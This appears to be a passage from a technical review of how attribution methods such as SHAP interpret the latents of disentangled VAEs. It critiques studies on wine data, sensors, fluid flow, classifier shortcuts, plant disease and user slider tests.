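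An attribution map for a single latent can still show that its label is wrong, for example when a latent labelled "hair colour" depends only on the background of a photograph. Even this check needs a suitable baseline, because a black baseline would give dark hair little importance whatever the latent encoded.

### Inputs that already have names

The inputs linked to a latent are easier to interpret in tables than in images, because a column means the same thing in every row. The alcohol column in a table of wines always holds alcohol content, whereas a given pixel may be part of a heart in one image and background in the next. Researchers can therefore average a latent's scores for each column over all rows and describe the result in words, though they still have to work out what the latent computes from those columns.

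Lang and colleagues built two tools for this purpose alongside bfVAE, their VAE with a capacity target and a total-correlation penalty. One tool uses the decoder. It moves latent $k$ through up to 1,000 evenly spaced values, holds the other latents fixed, and records the variance of each decoded column. Averaging over all rows gives a table of latents and columns. For small changes, the entry for column $j$ is approximately

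$$s_{jk}^2 \approx \Big(\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial z_k}\Big)^2\,\text{Var}(\delta_k)$$

where $g_j$ is the decoder's output for that column and $\delta_k$ is the change in the latent. With 1,000 steps from −5 to 5, the variance of $\delta_k$ is 8.4. If the column rises by 0.5 for each unit of the latent, its entry is 0.25 × 8.4 = 2.1. A column that falls at the same rate gets the same entry, so the table shows how strongly a column responds but not in which direction.

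The other tool uses the encoder. It predicts each latent's mean from the columns by linear regression and splits the coefficients into a table $D$, for effects specific to one latent, and a table $B$, for effects that several latents share:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_k \big\|\mu_k - (D_k+B_k)\,x\big\|^2 + \lambda_D\sum_{j,k}|D_{kj}| + \lambda_B\sum_j \max_k |B_{kj}|$$

Here $n$ is the number of rows. The penalty on $D$ includes every coefficient, while the penalty on $B$ includes only the largest one for each column. For a column with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.3 for two latents, the penalty is $1.1\lambda_D$ if both are in $D$ and $0.8\lambda_B$ if both are in $B$. Lang and colleagues interpret only $D$.

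In all the reported settings, the two penalties have equal weights, so $D$ may look more orderly than the latents are. With these weights, moving a column's coefficients to $B$ always gives a lower penalty than keeping more than one of them in $D$. The best solution for a single training run therefore lists each column under at most one latent in $D$, however entangled the latents are. Overlap can appear only when the results of several runs are averaged.

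### Matching latents across training runs

Averaging over runs is useful because a single run may be unusual, but the latents come out in a different order each time. Lang and colleagues match them with a procedure they call the greedy alignment strategy:

1. In each run, sort the latents into an informative and a collapsed group by their average divergence.
2. Choose the run with the most informative latents as the reference.
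3. Correlate each informative latent's row in the table with each row from the reference run.
4. Match the most strongly correlated pair, set it aside, and repeat until no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5.
5. Match the remaining latents at random, then average the tables.

Greedy matching can rule out better pairings. Suppose latent A in the reference run correlates at 0.90 with latent P and 0.85 with latent Q in another run, while latent B correlates at 0.80 with P and 0.10 with Q. The procedure matches A with P, which leaves B with Q, a correlation of only 0.10. Matching A with Q and B with P would give two strong pairs. Lang and colleagues mention Hungarian matching, which finds the best overall assignment, but leave the comparison to future work.

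The 0.5 threshold is also low for small tables, because two unrelated rows of 11 Gaussian numbers correlate above 0.5 about 6% of the time. If two runs each have five informative latents, one or two of the 25 possible pairs would pass by chance. An averaged table also doesn't show how many runs contained a given pattern, so a count of successful matches would be useful.

### White wines

The wine data contain 11 chemical measurements and a quality score for each wine. Lang and colleagues trained bfVAE with six latents on 3,918 wines, repeated the training ten times, and aligned the results. The decoder tool linked the latents to these columns:

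| Latent | Main columns | Interpretation by Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed acidity, citric acid, pH | Acidity |
| 2 | Chlorides | None beyond the column |
| 3 | Volatile acidity | None beyond the column |
| 4 | Density, alcohol, residual sugar, total sulphur dioxide | Flavour |
| 5 and 6 | None | Collapsed |

Latent 1 has the most convincing interpretation, because all three columns linked to it describe acidity. Latents 2 and 3 are easy to name but add little to the columns they follow. "Flavour" is a looser label for latent 4. Density depends on both sugar and alcohol, so the group may just reflect that physical relation. At least one run had five informative latents, while the averaged table has only four, so the fifth may not be stable.

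The decoder tool also moved each latent by up to 5 in either direction from its starting value, although about 99.7% of values under the prior lie within 3 of zero. The 11 largest entries in the table were at least 1.18. If the columns were standardised, each has a variance of only 1 across real wines, so the traversals probably included wines unlike any in the data.

Lang and colleagues tested a variable whose meaning was already known, the quality score, by feeding it to both the encoder and the decoder and then varying it like a latent. Alcohol responded most, with a variance of 0.54, followed by density (0.25), volatile acidity (0.17) and chlorides (0.14), while the other columns stayed below 0.10. They consider this result consistent with what is known about wine. This supports the tool but can't confirm the labels of the four learned latents.

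### An index of separation

To summarise a table in one number, Lang and colleagues multiply three quantities. One is the share of columns that have at least one large entry. Another measures how evenly the large entries are spread over the latents, so that the index is low if one latent dominates. The third measures how little the latents' rows overlap:

$$\frac{\sum_{k<j} \big\|\,|A_k| - |A_j|\,\big\|_1}{\sum_{k<j} \big(\|A_k\|_1 + \|A_j\|_1\big)}$$

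$A_k$ is the row for latent $k$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The index is 1 for two latents with rows (4, 0) and (0, 4), and 0.5 for two with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3).

The index doesn't require known factors, so it is practical for real data. On simulated tables, its values broadly matched scores that do use the factors. But it depends on the same assumption as the pixel maps, that different factors affect different inputs. Suppose one latent represents a wine's sweetness, which affects sugar and density, and another represents its strength, which affects density and alcohol. With columns for sugar, density and alcohol, the latents' rows might be (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2). Both latents are correct, but the index is only 0.5 because both affect density. Lang and colleagues give a similar reason for the low values on gene data, where one gene may take part in several biological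 processes.

For the wines, bfVAE's index is 0.39 with the decoder tool, about half its value with the regression tool. Some of that difference probably comes from the regression penalty, which favours tables without overlap. The comparison with β-VAE is also uncertain, because Lang and colleagues write that β-VAE has the highest decoder-based index on the wines, but the breakdown in their appendix gives it 0.18, less than half of bfVAE's.

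### CLAIRE: from factory sensors to latents

In *CLAIRE*, Ghahramani and Zhou (2026) applied SHAP to latents computed from industrial sensor readings. Their network is a denoising autoencoder trained both to rebuild clean readings from corrupted ones and to classify faults. The study shows how researchers use attributions to interpret latents, but it provides little evidence about disentanglement because the training objective penalizes the variance of the latents but not their dependence on one another.

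The two data sets were SECOM, which has more than 500 sensor features from a real semiconductor factory, and the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 variables. SHAP scored how much each input moved each of the 64 latents for SECOM and the 32 for the simulated plant. The calculation used marginal filling, which ignores correlations between the sensors.

Feature 13 was among the most influential inputs for all four SECOM latents that Ghahramani and Zhou plotted. It also ranked first on average over all 64 latents, just ahead of features 5 and 24. As with the pixel maps, an input that influences many latents does little to distinguish them. The analysis identifies sensors only by number, so an engineer could not say what a latent meant even if it depended on feature 13 alone.

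Ghahramani and Zhou then looked for the "true root causes of faults" by comparing scores between failed and successful products. Features 13, 24 and 12 had consistently high scores in predicted failures. High readings of feature 13 also had a stronger effect when feature 26 was high, which they interpret as a possible sign of a compound failure.

The evidence doesn't show what causes a fault. The scores describe how sensor readings affect the latents, but a separate non-linear classifier turns the latents into a prediction, so a reading that raises a latent could make a predicted fault more or less likely. Even if a reading did affect the prediction, the sensor might only be responding to a fault that began elsewhere.

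No evidence from outside the model confirmed the proposed causes. The simulated plant has labelled faults, so Ghahramani and Zhou could have checked whether the highest-scoring variables matched the source of each fault, but they report no such test. Their classifier was 94% accurate on SECOM, compared with 84% for one trained on the raw readings and 83% for one that used β-VAE latents. This is evidence that CLAIRE's latents are useful for prediction, but not that the interpretation of any one latent is correct. Ghahramani and Zhou acknowledge that linking the patterns to known faults would require experts who know the sensors.

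### X-CAL: from a simulated flow to latents

In fluid mechanics, a pixel's location can have a stable physical meaning. In *X-CAL*, Sanchis-Agudo, Cremades and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated flow around a square column fixed to a wall. The column never moves, so each pixel always shows the same place relative to it, such as just behind its top or near its base. They trained a β-VAE with three latents on 25,000 snapshots of a vertical slice through the flow, and the model reconstructed about 94% of the energy in the velocity fluctuations.

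They used Gradient SHAP to score every point in the slice for each latent, with 7,000 real snapshots as baselines instead of a blank image. They kept the points with high scores and compared them with what the decoder produced from each latent alone. From this, they concluded that the latents represent different parts of the wake and linked them to known vortices, such as the one that forms at the column's tip. They also measured how much each latent's past helps to predict the others' futures. They identified the third latent as an important influence on the other two and interpreted this as a causal link between regions of the flow.

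The regions are separate partly because the researchers removed points that were important to all three latents before comparing the maps. The paper also links the tip vortex to the attribution map of latent 2 in one passage and to that of latent 3 in a later one. As evidence that the latents are nearly uncorrelated, it gives the trace of their covariance matrix, which is about 3. But the trace sums only the variances, so it would be 3 for any three latents with variance 1, however correlated they were.

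The agreement between encoder and decoder is a useful consistency check, but both are parts of the same trained model. The comparison with known vortices uses outside knowledge, but the researchers made it by eye and already knew which vortices to expect.

Sanchis-Agudo and colleagues also tested the method on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations. They turned its three variables into images by giving each variable its own spatial pattern. In a network with three latents, one latent mainly shared information with the variable $z$ and another with $x$ and $y$. The decoded images resembled non-linear mixtures of the original patterns, but the attribution maps of both latents contained a butterfly shape, so latents that followed different variables again had similar maps. Sanchis-Agudo and colleagues warn that these latents can't be used to study the causal structure of the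 original Lorenz system. The same should apply at least as strongly to the wake, where the true factors are unknown.

A more independent test would be to remove the tip vortex from held-out snapshots, re-encode them, and check whether the latent named after the vortex changes more than the other two.

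## Do latents explain a model's decisions better than the raw inputs do?

A map of important pixels shows which parts of an image affect a classifier's output, but often not which property of those parts matters. If a diseased leaf is yellow and wrinkled in the same place, the map can't separate colour from texture. Latents could make that distinction if each one stood for a single property. However, the explanation would then depend on a second model, the VAE, whose faults could carry over into the explanation.

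### Splicing the latents of two images

The method of de Mijolla and colleagues computes Shapley values for latents and leaves the classifier as it is. When only some of an image's latents are known, it takes the rest from random other images, decodes each mixture and averages the classifier's outputs. These averages go into the usual Shapley formula. For example, suppose that a rule puts dSprites images with no white pixels in the top half into class 0, and that we want to explain this result for a very large heart near the bottom. With only two latents, the averages might be:

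| Latents kept from the heart | Share of mixtures in class 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Size | 0.30 |
| Vertical position | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Vertical position gets ½(0.60 + 0.70) = 0.65 and size gets ½(−0.10 + 0) = −0.05. Size counts slightly against class 0 because large shapes are more likely to reach the top half.

The actual test on dSprites used a similar rule, based on the number of white pixels in the top half of the image. The values correctly showed that vertical position and size mattered overall. For a single image with a shape of the largest size and no white pixels in the top half, vertical position accounted for most of the decision and size had a negative value, as in the example.

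But the VAE needed some help to find vertical position. De Mijolla and colleagues took a public, pre-trained β-TCVAE and rotated its latents until two of them lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes. If those two latents had run along the diagonals instead, the attribution would have been split between them, and a reader would have concluded that the rule depends on two diagonal positions. Researchers can make this correction only when they know the data set's factors.

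The method takes much less computation than Shapley values for pixels. Each value came from 10,000 random samples, so ten latents need 100,000. At the same rate, the 4,096 pixels of a dSprites image would need about 41 million.

On the MNIST digits, the rule to explain was whether a digit contains a hole, meaning a black area cut off from the edge of the image. The VAE had a separate latent variable for the digit's identity, and this latent mattered most. That makes sense, since 0, 6, 8 and 9 nearly always have a hole and 1, 3, 5 and 7 hardly ever do. Stroke thickness also mattered, and a thick stroke can close a hole. But the latent for thickness also changed the size of the hole, so its value can't show how much thickness alone contributes. Another latent, for writing style, mixed up 7s and 9s. De Mijolla and colleagues didn't measure how much this distorted the values.

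Their most persuasive comparison with pixels doesn't use a VAE. They trained a network to predict which celebrities in the CelebA photographs had the label "attractive", and several pixel attribution methods produced quite different maps for the same prediction. Shapley values for attributes such as gender, age and hair colour showed that gender had the largest influence. Changing individual attributes and running the network again gave results consistent with these values. The attributes came from an image-editing network trained on human labels, so the result supports explaining decisions through named properties, but not the claim that a VAE can find those properties without labels.

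*Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) compares the latents of a VAE with four other methods, including LIME and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values), for explaining one network that tells 3s from 8s. Only one latent changed the network's output, and the others changed the style of the digit. A pixel map can't separate style from identity, because both involve the same strokes. However, the comparison consists of example pictures, so readers must judge which explanation is clearer.

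All of these methods need a way to turn properties back into images. *Latent SHAP* (2022) avoids this requirement by using the statistical relationship between the inputs and the interpretable features. This risks crediting a feature just because it is correlated with something the model uses.

### Finding shortcuts

A common reason to explain a classifier is to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) train a β-VAE on the data and rank its latents in two ways, by how far apart a latent's distributions are for different classes (the largest Wasserstein distance between any two) and by the size of its weights in a linear classifier. A person then looks at traversals of the top latents, and at real images with extreme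 values of those latents, and decides whether each one is a legitimate feature or a shortcut.

| Data set | Shortcut | Rank by distance | Rank by weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake speech | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Celebrities' hair colour | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Coloured digits | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
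| Lemon quality | Zoom | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Water birds and land birds | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

Müller and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to review only the top three latents. But that number comes from the same six data sets, and the judge already knew to look for five of the shortcuts. Only the lemon shortcut was new, which arose because photographers had stood closer to the bad lemons than to the good ones. The method also needs a test on data without a shortcut, to see how often a judge would report one anyway.

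They compared the results with heatmaps for two of the data sets. For good lemons, the heatmaps mostly highlighted the background, which hints at the same shortcut. For hair colour, the heatmaps highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, with no sign that gender was involved. Latents have an advantage here, since gender has no location of its own in a photograph.

However, the heatmaps came from a separately trained network, while the VAE analysis describes the data, so the two methods didn't explain the same model. The VAE analysis shows that gender is correlated with hair colour and that a classifier could use that correlation, but not whether a particular classifier does.

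To address this problem, Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, train a β-TCVAE with ten latents, freeze its encoder and train a small network to classify images from the latents. They compute attributions from pixels to the decision, from latents to the decision, and from pixels to each latent. The pixel-to-latent attributions serve as a check on the label a person has given each latent.

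The first test used three handwritten digits, each of which always had its own hue in the training data. One latent captured both hue and digit, and the classifier relied on it almost entirely. When some training images were exceptions to this pairing, the classifier used more latents. All the classifiers scored 100% on ordinary images, but those trained with more exceptions did better on test images with altered properties. The attributions therefore showed a difference between the classifiers that their accuracy on ordinary images did not. The attributions couldn't show whether the first classifier used the hue or the digit, because both were in the same latent.

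In one case, the classifier sorted retina scans into healthy eyes and three diseases. Many scans have trimmed edges, and scans of one patient tend to have the same trim, so a network could use it to recognise patients instead of diseases. For one healthy scan, the pixel map highlighted the top and bottom of the image, which suggested that the classifier was using this shortcut. But the trim appeared mainly in latent 5, while the decision depended most on latent 2 (how bright and sharp the outer layer of the retina is) and latent 3 (how the retina curves). Klein and colleagues conclude that the classifier doesn't use the trim, and that cropping the scans to remove it could have done harm.

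The evidence comes from one scan, and the trim also affects latent 1, which captures many other features. In a scan with a large trim, several latents behaved less predictably. Across 200 scans, the most important latent was latent 9, which the paper does not label. A more direct test would be to add trimmed edges to scans that have none and see whether the diagnosis changes.

A skin-lesion example from Klein and colleagues shows how latents can help when a pixel map is uninformative. The classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and the pixel map spread the importance almost evenly over the image. Using the latents, they traced the error mainly to the size of the mole and the brightness of the skin. They leave it to an expert to decide whether either is a shortcut.

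Classifiers can use small markers printed on COVID-19 X-rays as shortcuts, but the VAE of Klein and colleagues didn't capture these markers. In such X-rays, Müller and colleagues did find the patient's position, which changes a large part of the picture. A VAE is therefore better suited to finding shortcuts that affect many pixels, and failing to find a shortcut with one is weak evidence that none exists.

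### How much accuracy do latents cost?

A classifier that uses only latents can't use anything the encoder discards. On the retina scans, the classifier of Klein and colleagues had a balanced accuracy (the average over the four classes) of 59.7% with β = 1 and 54.8% with β = 4. When they let the encoder's weights change during training on the diagnoses, accuracy rose to 82.8%, but nothing then kept the latents disentangled. An explanation of the weaker classifier may therefore be of little use for understanding the stronger one. On MNIST the gap was much smaller, with 94.8% for β = 1 and 96.1% when the encoder's weights could change.

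The loss was also smaller for plant diseases. *Achieving Explainability for Plant Disease Classification with Disentangled Variational Autoencoders* (Habaragamuwa, Oishi and Tanaka, 2021) splits the latents into two groups. A competing network is trained to identify the disease from the second group, and the encoder is penalised when that network succeeds. This pushes information about the disease into the first group, which is the only one the final classifier uses.

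To explain a decision, they adapt LIME. They move from the image's latents towards those of similar leaves in another class until the classifier changes its answer, and collect points on both sides of the decision boundary. A linear model fitted to these points gives each latent a weight, and a latent's importance is its weight times the difference between its values on the two sides. The decoder then shows how changing the most important latents changes the leaf.

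The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of VGG-11, a standard image classifier:

| Leaves | VGG-11 | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Grape, 4 classes | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Apple, 4 classes | 96.7% | 88.3% |
| Potato, 3 classes | 98.9% | 88.9% |
| Grape, 2 classes | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Apple, 2 classes | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Potato, 2 classes | 100.0% | 98.3% |

Each class has 30 test images, so the gap for the four classes of grape leaves is only three images out of 120 and could easily be chance. The gaps for apple (ten images out of 120) and potato (nine out of 90) are less likely to be. Longer training narrowed them.

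Habaragamuwa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on total correlation separated the features better but removed fine detail, which lowered accuracy on grape and apple leaves, where small spots matter. With only 20 latents, a change from yellow to green was easy to see, but reconstruction and accuracy were worse. The results in the table used 320 latents, too many for a person to inspect, so the explanations show only the most important ones. A single latent still often combined colour with shape, and some changes were hard to see. The case for latents over heatmaps is based on the argument about yellowing and wrinkling rather than a test comparing the two.

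The heartbeat study of Patlatzoglou and colleagues separates two sources of lost accuracy. They trained β-VAEs with four limits on the divergence and predicted age from the latents, once with linear regression and once with a neural network:

| Limit (nats) | Informative latents | Error in years, linear | Error in years, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 10.85 | 9.71 |
| 50 | 23 | 10.49 | 9.29 |
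| 100 | 29 | 10.17 | 8.93 |
| 200 | 51 | 10.07 | 8.52 |

Lowering the limit from 200 to 25 nats added 1.19 years to the network's error. At the highest limit, replacing the network with a linear formula added 1.55 years. Predictions of sex and mortality followed the same pattern. A researcher could avoid the linear formula's added error by using a neural network on the latents and explaining it with Shapley values, but the explanation would be less direct. To avoid the added error from a low limit, the researcher would have to explain 51 latents instead of 18.

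### Pixels and latents in a ferroelectric film

In *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships*, Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2025) explained predictions from both pixels and latents for the same material, a film of lead titanate. Lead titanate is a ferroelectric, which means it has a built-in electric polarization that a voltage can reverse. The film is divided into domains, which are regions of uniform polarization. The polarization points up or down through the film in c-domains and lies in the plane of the film in a-domains.

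A microscope tip measured how each spot responded to a voltage. A transformer (a network that assigns attention weights to its inputs) predicted four properties from an image patch of 9 × 9 pixels around the spot: the work needed to switch the polarization, the voltage needed to switch it, the bias (how far the response shifts towards positive or negative voltages), and the resonance frequency of the tip in contact with the film. A second transformer predicted the same properties from the two or ten latents of a VAE. This VAE stores the rotation of a patch separately, but Slautin and colleagues describe no extra penalty to disentangle the other latents.

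They first compared SHAP with attention weights on artificial spectra with three peaks, where the correct answer was the height of the first peak. Both methods highlighted the area around that peak. Attention located it more precisely, with an error of 0.08 against 0.31 for SHAP and a correlation with the true location of 0.97 against 0.45. SHAP scores rose with the peak's height, but attention weights did not. Neither method recovered the peak's width. This test used raw inputs, so it did not evaluate the latents.

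In plots of the two-latent model, only the bias clearly followed one of the latents. The other properties formed complicated patterns. SHAP and attention both gave more importance to some regions of the plot than to others, but SHAP scores changed gradually and attention weights in steps, perhaps because attention suits long lists of inputs and this model had only three (two latents and an angle). The results for pixels and for ten latents were as follows:

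| Property | Pixels | Ten latents |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Both methods favour the centre, and importance follows the c-domains | Both methods favour latents linked to the c-domains |
| Work to switch | Both favour the centre, and importance mostly follows the a-domains | SHAP weakly favours the latents linked to the c-domains |
| Voltage to switch | Weak preference for the centre, and importance mostly follows the a-domains | No clear pattern |
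| Resonance frequency | Attention slightly favours the centre, SHAP is flat, and walls between a- and c-domains stand out | No clear pattern |

The latent analysis confirmed the pixel result for the bias but was less informative about the other properties. Slautin and colleagues attribute this to the a-domains, whose dense structure was spread over several latents, so its effect could not be attributed to any single one. For the resonance frequency, the pixel analysis even distinguished walls between a- and c-domains from walls between two c-domains. Agreement between SHAP and attention is weaker evidence than it seems, because both describe the same transformer and would reflect the same mistakes. The known physics of these films provides stronger support.

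### Two engineering cases

Tran, Dolph and Zhao at NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether VAE features could help people trust autonomous aircraft (*Enhancing Neural Network Explainability with Variational Autoencoders*). Of the 32 latents of a VAE trained on faces, 14 had a clear effect on the picture. Some matched a single property fairly well, such as hair length, but the two latents for smiling also changed skin tone and other facial features.

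In a simulated search for a missing person, Tran and colleagues compared a computer-generated face with and without sunglasses. The latent they had labelled "sunglasses" changed far more than any other, so the system could in principle report that the two faces differ only in a removable item. This is a good kind of test because it changes one known thing in the input, but it used only one pair of images. They also trained a classifier that accurately told faces from other pictures, but it used reconstruction errors as well as latents, so its accuracy doesn't show how useful the latents were. They conclude that the features offer some justification for decisions, but that it is "currently not feasible to rely on these explainable features in critical systems".

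A case from mobile networks points against using latents at all. In *EXPLORA*, Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues (2023) wanted to explain a program that divides radio capacity among three groups of users. An autoencoder compresses 90 measurements, such as transmission rates and queue lengths, into nine numbers, and a network trained by trial and error uses these numbers to choose an action. SHAP could identify which of the nine mattered for an action, but they had no names, so an operator learned nothing about transmission rates or queues. Computing the SHAP scores took up to 26 hours. Decision trees trained to predict the action from the nine numbers were right only 19% to 59% of the time, depending on the experiment.

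Their alternative, EXPLORA, does not use the latents. It records how the network changes after each action and summarises the changes, for example that the program keeps the capacity split the same to hold the transmission rate steady. This took 2.3 seconds on average. Using these records to replace poor actions raised the median transmission rate by 4%.

This is evidence against explaining decisions through unlabelled latents, but it doesn't test disentangled ones. Fiandrino and colleagues describe a plain autoencoder with no penalty for dependence between latents, and they didn't try to label the latents. Without trees trained on the original 90 measurements for comparison, we also can't tell whether the latents are why the trees were poor. Applying SHAP to the autoencoder and the network as a single model would give scores for the named measurements, but would probably take even longer.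 SHAP is slower than EXPLORA partly because the two have different purposes. EXPLORA describes the consequences of actions, while SHAP scores the inputs that led to them.

### What a fair comparison needs

The best model for a fair comparison is an experiment without a VAE. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, generated pictures of two kinds of animal made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training data, colour and block shape were also related to the kind of animal. After training a classifier, they changed one property at a time to find out what it used:

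| Property | Predictions that flipped | Share of variance in output changes explained |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 |

The second measure is needed because changing even the irrelevant background flipped some predictions, though in no consistent direction. Once the right answers were known, 240 people each saw one of three explanations of this classifier and judged which properties were relevant to it. A simple grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's output worked better than automatically discovered concepts. It worked about as well as pictures altered to change the output, although the altered pictures helped people identify some properties more accurately.

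A version for latents would explain one classifier with attributions to raw inputs, attributions to latents, and a grid of sorted examples. The classifier's rule should involve properties that share pixels, which favours attributions to latents, and a small local detail, which favours attributions to raw inputs. The researchers would have to settle the latents' labels before computing any attributions, and assign participants at random to the three explanations.

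An explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts how the classifier responds when a property changes. Researchers should test this on newly generated images as well as on the VAE's reconstructions. If the classifier runs on latents, they should report how much less accurate it is than one that runs on the raw inputs. If it runs on images, they should report how often its prediction changes when a reconstruction replaces the original. They should also count the compute used to train the VAE, which can far exceed the compute used for the attributions.

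The existing studies each meet part of this standard:

| Study | Raw inputs and latents compared on one model | Checked against a known rule | Test with users | Accuracy lost | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Mijolla and colleagues | Faces only, without a VAE | Yes | No | No | Number of samples |
| Müller and colleagues | No | Known shortcuts in the data | No | No | No |
| Klein and colleagues | Yes | Coloured digits | No | Yes | No |
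| Habaragamuwa and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Patlatzoglou and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Slautin and colleagues | No, one model for each | Spectra only, without latents | No | No | No |
| Tran and colleagues | No | One pair of faces | No | No | No |
| Fiandrino and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sixt and colleagues | No VAE | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because the white-pixel rule of de Mijolla and colleagues has a known answer and a public VAE. Researchers would mainly need to add pixel maps and a grid of sorted examples, and recruit participants.

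## Can people understand and use the latents?

The most direct way to test whether people can understand and use the latents is to give them a task that involves controlling them. Ross and colleagues made each latent a slider on a web page. The page shows a fixed target picture and a second picture that the sliders control, and the user moves the sliders until the two match. Someone who knows that one slider sets size and another sets horizontal position can go almost straight to the right settings, while someone who doesn't has to experiment.

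### The slider task

For each question, the software draws two sets of latent values from held-out data and decodes both. One set gives the sliders' starting positions and the other gives the target. The target is itself a decoder output, so an exact match always exists. For dSprites, the page shows how well the two pictures $x$ and $x'$ agree, measured as

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i |x_i - x'_i|}{\sum_i \big(|x_i| + |x'_i|\big)}$$

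and the user has to reach 90%. A white square 20 pixels wide that is right in every way except for sitting two columns too far left just passes, because 80 of the 800 white pixels in the two pictures disagree. Users who had actively tried for 30 seconds without success could move on.

Ross and colleagues compared three models with five latents each. The first was a plain autoencoder, which has no divergence penalty and usually produces heavily entangled latents. The second was a VAE, and the third was a decoder that took the true factors as inputs, so its latents were as disentangled as possible. The study used dSprites and a new data set, Sinelines, in which each example is the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. Its factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

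The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Fifteen people worked on each data set, and each tried all three models in random order, with five targets per model. The main measure was the share of targets they matched. The software also recorded time, slider movements and the remaining error, and participants rated the difficulty from 1 to 7. In the table, DCI is the disentanglement score and the figures in brackets are standard deviations across people.

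| Data set | Model | DCI | Targets matched | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% (19) | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% (33) | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% (26) | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% (26) | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% (28) | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% (19) | 4.0 |

The gap between the plain autoencoder and the true factors is far too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that the VAE falls between them. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so a result needs p < 0.00011 to be significant after Bonferroni correction, and none of the VAE's differences in targets matched meets that threshold. With only 15 people, who varied widely, the VAE's true average on dSprites could be anywhere from about 33% to 69%.

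The two VAEs had the same DCI score, but people found the Sinelines one much easier to use. They rated it about as difficult as the true factors, while their rating of the dSprites VAE was closer to that of the plain autoencoder. Comments from three graduate students who thought aloud as they worked suggest why. The Sinelines VAE had one slider for slope and another for height. On dSprites, one student found that two sliders moved the shape diagonally and in a curved path, and had to experiment with them. Those two latents mix horizontal and vertical position, much like the rotated latents in the impossibility argument, which made them hard for this student to use. With the true factors, the same student named all five sliders during the first question.

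### Handwritten digits

The slider task also works on MNIST, which has no list of true factors. Ross and colleagues gave 105 people one model each, with seven digits to match and a lower threshold of 75% overlap. Besides the plain autoencoder and the VAE, they tested InfoGAN, a β-TCVAE with β = 10, and a β-TCVAE trained with digit labels, which had an extra control for choosing the digit. The results for five latents, with 15 people per model, were as follows:

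| Model | Targets matched | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 38% (23) | 5.6 |
| VAE | 40% (31) | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 51% (31) | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 62% (26) | 5.0 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% (24) | 3.4 |

A plain VAE was no easier to use than a plain autoencoder here. The total-correlation penalty seems to have helped, because people matched 22 percentage points more targets with the β-TCVAE than with the VAE. But a rough 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the published spreads, runs from about 1 to 43 points. Ross and colleagues conclude that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also improve interpretability on real data. The evidence for this is suggestive for models trained without labels and stronger for the model with digit labels. Even that model's lead over the plain autoencoder reaches the corrected significance threshold only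 for remaining error, not for targets matched (p = 0.0006).

These figures are affected by the choice to include only the 105 of 156 participants who matched at least one of the seven digits. Among the versions with ten latents, 42% of those who tried the plain autoencoder qualified, compared with 88% for the β-TCVAE with digit labels. Those who qualified averaged 35% and 71%. Counting everyone excluded as zero would lower the averages to about 15% and 62%, so the filter probably makes the difference between the models look smaller than it is. But several people never noticed the buttons for choosing the digit, and excluding them raises the scores of the models that had those buttons.

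The task also can't penalise a model for losing small details, because each target comes from the model's own decoder. The β-TCVAE reconstructed real digits less accurately than the plain autoencoder (an error of 25.4 against 15.5). People may therefore find a model easy to control partly because it can generate a narrower range of images.

### The names people gave

Ten students also tried three of the digit models while thinking aloud, five of them with five latents and five with ten. They could type a name next to each slider. These are some of the names for the models with five latents:

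| Model | Slider | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 2 | "thickness" |
| Plain autoencoder | 5 | None |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | "thickness", "0-1", "closedness", "2-0" |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | "ccw", "6-7", "7-6?" |
| With digit labels | Digit | "number", "Digit", "Class", "digit" |
| With digit labels | 2 | "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate", "skew rotate cw/ccw" |
| With digit labels | 4 | "thickness", "Wide", "width", "horiz thickness somewhat" |

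("Ccw" means counterclockwise.) On average, only one user in five could name a given latent of the plain autoencoder. Most users offered names for the β-TCVAE's latents, but many of the names describe one digit turning into another, which means the slider mixed the digit's identity with its style. Users agreed much more when the digit had its own control. Even in that model, the fourth latent was ambiguous, since it could be the width of the stroke or of the whole digit.

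In the β-TCVAE with ten latents, users gave three sliders names such as "ignore" and "nothing" to mark them as having no effect. So people can spot collapsed latents without seeing their KL divergence.

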